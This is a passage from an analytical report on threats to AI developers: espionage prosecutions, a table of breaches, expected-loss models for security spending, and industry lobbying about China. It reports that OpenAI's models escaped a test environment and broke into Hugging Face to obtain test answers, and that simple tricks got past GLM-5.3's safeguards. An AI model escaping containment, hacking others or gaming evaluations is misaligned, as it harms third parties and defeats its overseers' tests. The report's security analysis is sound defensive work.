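On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding was also ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the same prison term but puts the fine at $25,000.

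Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal against this kind of acquittal, because an appeal court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. The Justice Department did not say in August whether it would appeal.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities connected with MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. The government first used it in February 2026. The law firm Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*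 explains that the law can reach people whom American courts cannot.

The law does not require a link to the Chinese state, and officials can impose the sanctions without a trial, so the sanctions are not new evidence of such a link. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) described Ding as convicted of economic espionage but did not mention that the judge had overturned those convictions two months earlier.

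### An intelligence officer, a pigment and a telephone company

Prosecutors can prove a link to the Chinese state when the defendant works for it. Yanjun Xu was an officer in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security who cultivated experts at foreign aviation companies. In 2017 he helped arrange a talk by a GE Aviation engineer at a university in Nanjing, then began asking the engineer for technical information about jet engines. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018 after he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer.

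A jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors had his messages and other records from his phones and online accounts, and his job left little doubt that he meant to benefit the Chinese state. He received a 20-year sentence and returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. The FBI controlled what the GE engineer sent Xu, so prosecutors proved a state-directed attempt rather than a completed theft. Ding did obtain the files, but prosecutors failed to connect his theft to the state.

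The DuPont case concerned titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Prosecutors said Chinese officials had made improving its production a national priority and had enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California. Liew allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million to supply DuPont's methods to Pangang, a state-owned group. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

The prosecution of Pangang itself was the first under the Act against a company owned by the Chinese government. It began in 2012 but did not reach trial until 7 July 2026, partly because the companies argued that they had not properly received the court's summons and that they were immune as arms of a foreign state. Six days into the trial, the Justice Department dropped the case permanently and gave no reason. Sidley notes that it is hard to prove conduct that took place across borders decades ago.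 A change in policy towards China could also explain the decision, so the dismissal is poor evidence about whether the charges were true.

In November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets and bank fraud. Prosecutors described routers containing code copied from a competitor, and a worker who took a robotic arm from a rival's laboratory to photograph and measure it. The jury acquitted the company of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge prosecutors had used to portray it as a criminal enterprise. Huawei, which plans to appeal, said the case rested on isolated misconduct by a few of its more than 200,000 employees (Sisak and Neumeister 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*).

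Huawei was not charged with economic espionage, so the jury did not have to decide whether the company stole for the Chinese state, and it made no such finding. The verdict is strong evidence that a major Chinese company stole American technology. People who already regard Huawei as part of the state will also take it as evidence about Beijing.

### Two ways to read the record

Critics can say that officials claimed more than they could prove. Rozhavsky's statement about Ding is a clear example because it went beyond the charge. If the critics are generally right, theft charges would usually hold up under close examination, but claims about the state would not. Defendants' private records would mostly show commercial motives. Prosecutors would also treat similar thefts more leniently when no Chinese company stood to gain, a pattern researchers have looked for in the prosecutions of Chinese-born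 academics.

Defenders of the warnings can answer that a criminal trial is the wrong way to measure this danger. The state may work through companies that have their own reasons to steal, and the most revealing records are in China. Prosecutors may also have intelligence that they cannot use in court without exposing how they got it. If the defenders are right, prosecutors will prove state direction mainly when they catch an intelligence officer or obtain one's messages. Defectors, intercepted communications or leaked files will also eventually show state direction in some cases that courts treated as commercial. If such evidence never emerges, the argument starts to resemble the circular reasoning Kaufmann described.

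Intelligence analysts and criminal courts use very different standards of proof. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. Courts do not put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but suppose it means 95%. If analysts correctly put the chance of state involvement at 70% in each of ten cases, about seven will involve the state, but a jury with the same evidence should acquit in all ten. The acquittals would therefore not show that the analysts were wrong. But an official who announced that all ten defendants had acted for Beijing would be wrong about roughly three of them.

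Ding's case fits the critics' reading better. Investigators had his devices, his cloud accounts, his pitches to investors and his company's internal memo, so a shortage of records is a poor explanation for the result. They found a man who was trying to get rich with his employer's technology and thought the government might be a useful customer. Xu's case supports the other reading, since the evidence was strong once the FBI had caught an officer and obtained his records. It also shows that some official claims about Chinese espionage can be proved in court. A few cases that prosecutors chose to bring cannot show how often either pattern occurs.

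Google lost the files no matter whom Ding hoped to benefit, so an AI company can protect itself without first proving a link to the Chinese state. Proof matters more when the response falls on a person, because someone who may lose a job or a visa over a suspected link to Beijing has a much stronger claim to see that link proved.

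## Who has breached AI companies so far

No state, Chinese or otherwise, is publicly known to have taken the weights of a leading developer's model. State hackers have broken into companies that AI developers rely on, but most known incidents involved employees, criminals, business partners or mistakes. Known incidents are a poor guide to who is most dangerous, because criminals often announce their thefts while spies try to hide them.

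### The known incidents

The table covers 21 incidents since 2022 at AI developers, their chip suppliers and other companies that serve them. It leaves out failed phishing, distillation and attacks on the companies' users. For example, it excludes a May 2026 attack in which someone put malware on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the name of a real OpenAI model. The fake page showed about 244,000 downloads, but nobody had broken into either company.

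| Date | Victim | Who did it | Method | What they took or exposed | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Nvidia | Criminal group Lapsus$ | Broke into the company network | Source code, staff logins, certificates for signing software | Strong: a London jury linked two teenage members to it |
| 2022–23 | Google | Employee, Linwei Ding | Copied files to personal accounts | Chip and data-centre designs | Strong for the theft; a judge rejected the link to the Chinese state |
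| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Outside hacker | Entered internal messaging systems | Details of technical discussions | Weak: the company's own belief |
| March 2023 | Meta | Unknown, probably someone with research access | Posted files online | Weights of the LLaMA model | Weak |
| May 2023 | Microsoft | Chinese state hackers | Forged logins with a stolen key | Email of more than 20 organisations | Strong: Microsoft and a US government review |
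| November 2023 | Microsoft | Russian foreign intelligence | Guessed the password of an old test account | Executives' email, some source code | Strong: Microsoft and US agencies |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Employee of a customer | Posted files online | Weights of an older model | Moderate: Mistral's statement |
| May 2024 | Hugging Face | Unidentified | Entered its application-hosting service | Possibly passwords and keys | None |
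| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Accident | Left a database open to the internet | Chat histories and keys | Not applicable |
| July 2025 | xAI | Employee leaving for OpenAI | Allegedly copied company files | Files about the Grok models | Moderate: a lawsuit and an alleged admission |
| August 2025 (charges) | TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips | Former and serving employees | Allegedly copied confidential files | Details of its most advanced manufacturing process | Moderate: criminal charges in Taiwan |
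| November 2025 | Mixpanel, an OpenAI supplier | Unidentified | Sent deceptive text messages to staff | Names and email addresses of OpenAI customers | None confirmed |
| February 2026 (charges) | Google and others | Three engineers | Allegedly copied company files | Processor security files, allegedly taken to Iran | Moderate: a US indictment |
| March 2026 | Mercor, a supplier of training data | Criminals | Tampered with open-source software | Company data, amount uncertain | Moderate: criminal groups claimed it |
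| March 2026 | Anthropic | Accident | Misconfigured website storage | Drafts about the unreleased Mythos model | Not applicable |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Accident | Packaging error in a software release | Source code of Claude Code | Not applicable |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | North Korean state hackers | Tampered with open-source software | Nothing that OpenAI could find | Moderate: Google's analysts |
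| April 2026 | Anthropic, through a supplier | Members of an online forum | Used a contractor's access | Use of Mythos, but not its weights | Moderate: press interviews |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI's own models, during a test | Broke into its servers | Internal data, credentials, test answers | Strong: OpenAI acknowledged it |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Security start-up Hacktron | Took over two employee accounts | Access to the accounts | Strong |
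| September 2026 | OpenAI | Employee, allegedly | Hid a recording device | Unknown | One criminal charge, which he denies |

Employees and former employees are the largest group, with five incidents. States account for three, and criminals and private hackers together account for another three. Three more involved customers, contractors or researchers who probably had some permitted access, and three were accidents. In two cases, nobody has publicly identified the intruders. The security start-up and OpenAI's models account for the rest. Counting business partners' staff as insiders would raise the insiders' total from five to eight, so the ranking depends partly on the categories. The count also gives an embarrassing leak the same weight as a serious theft.

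Of the perpetrators, only Ding and the hackers who broke into Microsoft in 2023 had a known connection with China. Microsoft develops AI and supplied most of OpenAI's computing power at the time, but those hackers were reading government email. The Russian operation also collected email, and the North Koreans tampered with a software library that millions of programmers use. OpenAI was probably one of many accidental victims. None of the three operations is known to have been aimed at AI technology.

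In 2024, RAND cited two public leaks of model weights, one from Meta and one from Mistral. Any government could have downloaded those models without stealing anything.

The unauthorised use of Mythos in April 2026 required little skill. Anthropic had restricted the model because it was unusually good at hacking. On the day Anthropic announced it, a few enthusiasts from a private online forum gained access, partly through one member's job at a contractor. They reportedly guessed the model's web address from details exposed when criminals breached Mercor, a supplier.

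xAI's case concerned an American competitor. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he sold about $7 million of its stock, copied confidential files and tried to hide what he had done. It also said he had admitted taking files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. When xAI sued OpenAI as well, a judge dismissed the first version of that suit in February 2026, because xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself. A lawsuit can slow a rival's hiring, so xAI had a commercial reason to put its case strongly.

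In 2024, Hugging Face found that someone had broken into Spaces, its service for hosting applications, and might have obtained the secret keys that applications use to reach other services. It cancelled the exposed keys, according to SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack*. The intruders were still unidentified when Stahie (2024) described the breach in *Unknown People Fraudulently Accessed Spaces from AI Company ‘Hugging Face’*.

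Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the second break-in either when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It could say only that an autonomous AI system had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. An analyst judging by skill alone might well have suspected a state. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and they had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

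Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argued that a debate about whether America or China was ahead had produced few tools for dealing with such an incident. Hugging Face had found and disclosed the break-in before OpenAI said anything publicly, so the break-in itself was real, though the paper reported that a few cynics thought OpenAI was exaggerating to advertise its technology. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests.

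### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times based this account on two anonymous sources, and The Star reprinted the report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

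OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023, but the public did not find out until the Times reported it 15 months later. The executives had decided not to announce it because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not tell the FBI.

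The concern for customers matches American data-breach laws, which mostly protect personal information, but a rival might value the technical discussions more than a customer list. The executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual is hard to assess. OpenAI reached it without the FBI, which could have compared the intrusion with others, and a competent spy would try to look like a private individual. The executives may still have been right, and nobody has published evidence that a state was involved.

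The intrusion nevertheless became part of the argument about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board afterwards that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The break-in was a good reason to worry about the company's defences, but it was not evidence that China had tried to get in. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him in 2024 for leaking other information, and called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns were not the reason.

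AI companies were less worried then about what a thief could do with a model. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in 2024 that the theft of the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm. Today's models are far more capable, so her answer is weak evidence about the consequences of a theft now.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. People often used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

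The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October. Cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to use it. On 5 October, after the device was found, they recorded him looking behind the television. Security staff found a second device in a bag he had left unattended, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026). Investigators say someone used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a recorder and encrypt its memory card.

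Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one crime, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Prosecutors have not charged him with trade secret theft, economic espionage or acting as a foreign agent, and they do not have to prove why he wanted the recordings. The espionage counts against Ding failed on the question of intent, which prosecutors have so far avoided in this case.

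In the announcement of the arrest, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case underscored the importance to national security of "winning the global super intelligence race", using the administration's term for AI. But the complaint did not allege spying (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). In a later filing, prosecutors said Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

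Prosecutors raised Alfozan's Saudi contacts mainly to argue that he would flee if released. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. His reply sounds more like that of a man considering a job offer than a spy taking orders, though he could have been both.

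Alfozan had also booked one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby for 12 October. His wife and son left the day after his arrest. Prosecutors said a Saudi military official had booked and paid for their tickets. Alfozan's lawyers said he had bought the original tickets for about two months of paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged installation. They also said the official was his wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

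The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay the defendant's entire bail. Judge Alex Tse compared this to a blank cheque and kept him in jail. Many governments help citizens arrested abroad, but few offer unlimited bail. The offer is a good reason to worry that he might flee, but weak evidence that he had been working for Saudi Arabia.

On 24 November Judge Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan had stolen trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of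 Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They had found hundreds of audio files on his computer and were still investigating what he meant to do with them, IANS reported.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, and it scheduled a hearing for 3 December. KQED's headline, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, went beyond the charge against him. OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

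If prosecutors prove a Saudi connection, it will be to a country that is a US partner. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, invested $3 billion in xAI. A developer that planned only for Chinese spies would have had no particular reason to watch Alfozan.

### Why the count misleads

Criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim what they have taken, and they often tell the public too. Lapsus$ boasted about stealing from Nvidia and threatened to publish more files unless the company removed limits on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. Spies, by contrast, usually gain most if the victim never notices.

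Companies can also keep many breaches quiet. Since 2023 the United States has required publicly traded companies to disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, but OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned for nearly all the period in the table. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury.

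Employees probably account for a smaller share of breaches than court cases suggest. An employer knows their names and can examine their laptops, whereas a hacker abroad may never be identified. The number of cases also depends on how many investigators are looking. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Biden administration created in 2023, had brought charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024, according to IANS. The Trump administration later disbanded it.

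A hypothetical example shows how much these differences can matter. Suppose the public knows of 12 criminal breaches and one state breach. Suppose also that 60% of criminal breaches become public, but only 5% of state breaches. Dividing each number by its disclosure rate gives an estimate of the true total:

- Criminal breaches: 12 ÷ 0.60 = 20
- State breaches: 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

Criminals seemed to be responsible for 12 times as many breaches as states, but the estimated numbers of breaches by the two groups are equal. It is plausible that the public learns of as few as 5% of state breaches. That would be the share if victims detected a quarter of them, correctly identified a state in half of those, and announced 40% of the ones they identified.

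Nobody knows the real rates, however, and other guesses give very different results.

| Criminal breaches that become public | State breaches that become public | Estimated criminal breaches | Estimated state breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 1% | 20 | 100 |
| 60% | 25% | 20 | 4 |
| 30% | 5% | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | 50% | 13 | 2 |

The estimate of state breaches ranges from 2 to 100, although the number of known cases is the same in every row. Even with a reliable disclosure rate, the estimate would be very uncertain because it would rest on one known case. If 5% of state breaches became public, five breaches would produce at least one public case about 23% of the time, and fifty would produce at most one about 28% of the time. One public case would therefore not be surprising with either five or fifty breaches.

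The same arithmetic can make a threat look as large as someone wants. An official who assumes that only 1% of state breaches become public can estimate 100 breaches from one known case, but the other 99 come entirely from the assumption. Thorough searches of developers' networks for old intrusions would provide much better evidence.

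## Setting priorities among states, criminals and insiders

Good general data support critics who say that fear of China distracts companies from more likely attackers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Outsiders caused 88% of them. Organised criminals accounted for 87% of the outsiders and state-linked groups for 15%, with some breaches counted in both groups, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the Russian security company Positive Technologies.

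Most of these victims were very different from AI developers. Espionage was a motive in only 2% of breaches in healthcare and 3% in finance, but in 15% in manufacturing and 21% in education. AI developers hold valuable research, so they probably have more in common with victims in manufacturing and education. Breaches by spies are also the least likely to become known. In any case, the most frequent attackers are not necessarily the most harmful, since a single theft of model weights in a decade may do more damage than a gang's yearly thefts of customer records.

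### Expected loss

A common way to combine frequency and damage is to multiply three numbers:

Expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from one success

The table applies this to an imaginary AI developer. Only the state is trying to steal the model weights. All the inputs are invented except the harm from a criminal breach, which is close to the $4.99 million worldwide average cost of a data breach in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026).

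| Attacker | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 40 | 5% | $5 million | $10 million |
| Insiders | 2 | 25% | $30 million | $15 million |
| State, low estimate of harm | 0.5 | 10% | $100 million | $5 million |
| State, high estimate of harm | 0.5 | 10% | $5 billion | $250 million |

On the low estimate, roughly what it cost to train a leading model in 2023, the state is a smaller problem than criminals or insiders. On the high estimate it is by far the largest of the three, even though its attacks are no more frequent or likely to succeed.

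The company should spend first on whatever prevents the most loss per dollar. Suppose it can buy three defences, each of which prevents some share of the loss from each attacker.

| Defence | Annual cost | Criminal loss prevented | Insider loss prevented | State loss prevented | Loss avoided per dollar, low estimate | Loss avoided per dollar, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | $4 million | 60% | 20% | 5% | $2.31 | $5.38 |
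| Limits on copying | $5 million | 10% | 50% | 10% | $1.80 | $6.70 |
| Isolated network for the weights | $20 million | 0% | 20% | 80% | $0.35 | $10.15 |

On the low estimate, for example, spending $4 million on basic controls prevents $6 million of loss from criminals, $3 million from insiders and $0.25 million from states, a total of $9.25 million.

The defences rank in opposite orders under the two estimates. The order reverses when the assumed harm from stolen weights passes about $1.5 billion, and the isolated network does not cover its cost until the harm reaches $425 million. These thresholds also depend on the state's chance of success. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, the order would not reverse until the harm reached about $15 billion.

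Exaggerating the estimate of harm therefore distorts priorities the most. Anyone who wants a company to prepare for China, or to ignore it, can get the desired ranking by changing that one number, which nobody can check. But people can also disagree honestly because they count different losses. A developer that would lose $100 million should start with basic controls. A government that expects $5 billion of damage to the whole country would want the isolated network, and might have to pay for it, since Nevo and others expect companies to underinvest in protecting the public.

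### The case for basics first

Basic controls include logins that resist phishing, usually through a physical key that works only on the genuine website. They also include giving each employee and program as little access as possible, checking suppliers, installing security updates quickly and monitoring for unusual activity.

Secure logins would not be enough on their own. Verizon found that attackers most often got in through software flaws, which accounted for 31% of breaches, compared with 16% for phishing and 13% for misused passwords and other credentials. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 days to 43. Third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, and only 23% of them had fully fixed missing or weak multifactor login on their cloud accounts.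 The figures cover how attackers got in, not what would have stopped them, but it is fair to infer that basic controls would have stopped most of them.

AI is making slow updates more dangerous. In a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A criminal who can use a model this way no longer needs the skills that once separated the lower attacker tiers from the higher ones.

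Basic controls also make things harder for states, which use easy methods when those work. Russian intelligence got into Microsoft in 2023 by guessing the password of an old test account. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights in 2024 and judged only eight to be feasible for state-level operations but not for anyone weaker. Blocking the easy methods forces a state to use rarer ones, such as software flaws that nobody else has found, which it risks losing if the victim notices. The state may still get in, because strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't close gaps elsewhere.

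RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But it advises companies that need to advance several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures early, alongside the basics.

### The case for starting with the strongest attacker

The opposing case rests mainly on that exception. A calculation of this year's losses undervalues a defence that takes three years to build. If a developer expects the harm from stolen weights to pass $1.5 billion in 2029, it has to start work on an isolated network in 2026, when, by the same calculation, the money would still be better spent elsewhere.

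Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect model weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the hardware. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, and an AI developer that does not ask for them during the design stage cannot add them later. The security claims for current commercial chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell, exclude physical attacks. The task force behind the SL5 standard wants companies to prepare enough in advance to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding they need it. This preparation would cost much less than operating at SL5 from the start, but much of the money would be wasted if the need never came.

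Experts disagree about what the extra money buys, which weakens this case. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading cyber power. If either group is right, a developer should stop at SL3. The highest security levels also slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that protecting methods against the most capable states could mean restricting remote work, travel and communication.

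### When one attacker works for another

Criminals, insiders and states often work together, although the calculation above counts them separately. In 2017 the US Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with paying criminal hackers to break into email accounts. One of the hackers had helped steal data on 500 million Yahoo accounts and allegedly also used his access to make money for himself. State-sponsored groups had a financial motive in 28% of the incidents involving them in Verizon's 2025 data, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

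No public case shows a state buying a criminal's access to an AI developer, but it would be an obvious thing to try. A state could also recruit an employee, as Chinese intelligence tried to do at GE Aviation.

Even a small overlap between insiders and states changes the ranking. In the example, insiders succeed about once every two years. If one in fifty of those thefts delivers the weights to a state and causes $5 billion in harm, the expected annual loss from insiders rises by $50 million. Limits on copying would then avoid $11.70 of loss per dollar spent, compared with $10.65 for the isolated network. A developer worried mainly about China may therefore get the most for its money by controlling what its employees can copy, regardless of where they were born.

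### Shared defences and real choices

Limits on copying serve both aims because they work the same way whoever does the copying. One such limit caps how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 100 kilobytes per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 230 days to get out, which gives the company time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such caps extremely useful, while others thought they would fail or interfere too much with legitimate work. Caps cannot protect training methods, because a kilobyte of text would get out in a hundredth of a second.

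| Defence | Criminals | Insiders | States | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant logins and fast updates | Strong | Weak | Some | Staff time |
| Least access | Strong | Strong | Some | Slower collaboration |
| Supplier checks | Strong | Weak | Some | Fewer suppliers to choose from |
| Monitoring | Strong | Strong | Some | Staff and privacy |
| Limits on copying weights, approval by two people | Some | Strong | Some | Slower research |
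| Isolated network | Some | Some | Strong | Money and slower research |
| Shielded buildings, tamper-resistant chips | Little | Little | Strong | Money and years of preparation |

On these ratings, which are rough judgements, a developer should buy the first five defences whichever attacker it fears most. Shielding a building so that spies cannot pick up stray electronic signals is a harder choice, because it does almost nothing about a careless contractor and competes with the other defences for the same budget and few security engineers.

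Plans that leading developers published in 2025 cast doubt on the idea that they had neglected criminals in order to prepare for China. When Anthropic tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model that May, it aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. The measures were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic also introduced early limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights. Google DeepMind planned SL3 security for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Neither company promised to withstand a state's top-priority operation.

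The critics still have reason to doubt how well companies carry out such plans. In 2026, failures of basic security let a few hobbyists reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor's access and let a start-up take over two OpenAI employees' accounts.

### What a stolen model is worth

The harm from stolen weights decides the ranking, and it depends partly on how soon the thief could have had a similar model for free. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this by taking an open-weight model's score on a general ability index and looking back to the first public closed model that had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

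Theft of a closed model's weights is less valuable when open models lag only briefly behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same score. Someone who stole Fable 5.1's weights on its release day would have had about two months before anyone could download a comparable model. A thief who took them in December would have gained little except Fable's particular strengths.

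The lag is longer for hacking skills. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

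Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months for an earlier model, GLM-5.2, shorter than the lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap grew again. For general ability, *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private results may be more accurate.

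These estimates count from public release, so an unreleased model is worth more to a thief. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, a thief inside its network could have had a lead of about five months instead of two. The security specialist Alex Stamos told Axios that Chinese companies may have unreleased models as well. The better those models are, the less China would gain from stealing an American one.

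Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company restricted in April, shows how quickly such an advantage can shrink. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late September the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could also build sophisticated attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with open-weight models, but Epoch AI's scores also put the two models close together, at 165 for Mythos Preview and 160 for GLM-5.3. A hacker who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had about five months before anyone could download a similarly capable model.

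Including the lag in the expected-loss calculation can change the ranking. Suppose a thief does $500 million of harm for every month that the stolen model has no free equivalent. A lead of 64 days would mean about $1 billion in harm, below the $1.5 billion at which the ranking reverses. A lead of six to seven months would mean $3 billion to $3.5 billion, well above it. The same developer could therefore reasonably put basic controls first for an ordinary released model and isolation first for an unreleased one that is exceptionally good at hacking.

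What a thief can do with a stolen model also depends on how many chips it has. Two terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of 16 Nvidia H200 chips, so a small hacking unit could run the model fairly easily. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies to do AI research, would take far more chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, although smuggled chips are hard to count.

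China's smaller share of chips would matter most if the stolen model could automate AI research. On those figures, China could run about one copy for every seven in the United States if both countries used the same proportion of their chips for it. Even with the same model, China's research would probably move more slowly.

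## Who gains from framing AI security around Chinese theft

Most people who estimate how much harm a stolen model would do stand to gain or lose from the policy their estimate supports. In public, they usually argue about losing a race to China and only sometimes about theft. The two fears are connected, because a theft matters more if even a small lead matters, but evidence that one is exaggerated doesn't show that the other is.

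### AI developers and Nvidia

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, gives the fullest account of the companies' lobbying. *US-China AI Race* (2023), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, covers the earlier years. The table draws on both and on *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper about competition with China.

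| Company | Argument about China | Policy it supported | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Looser copyright rules, faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI | Training data, computing power, customers |
| Meta | Breaking up or restricting American companies helps Chinese ones | No break-up, lighter privacy and state AI laws | Its existing business |
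| Google, through a lobby group | Antitrust bills would expose American data and technology to foreigners | Rejection of the bills | Its existing business |
| Nvidia | America wins by spreading its technology | Looser limits on chip exports | Sales to China |
| Anthropic | Chinese companies keep up through distillation and gaps in chip controls | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation | Weaker Chinese competitors |

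OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, and cited it in support of every proposal. Looser copyright rules, which it requested, would have given OpenAI more training data but would not have prevented espionage. Google also asked for copyright exceptions in its comments on the plan, and complained that export rules burdened American cloud companies.

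OpenAI was using the argument before it released its best-known products. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

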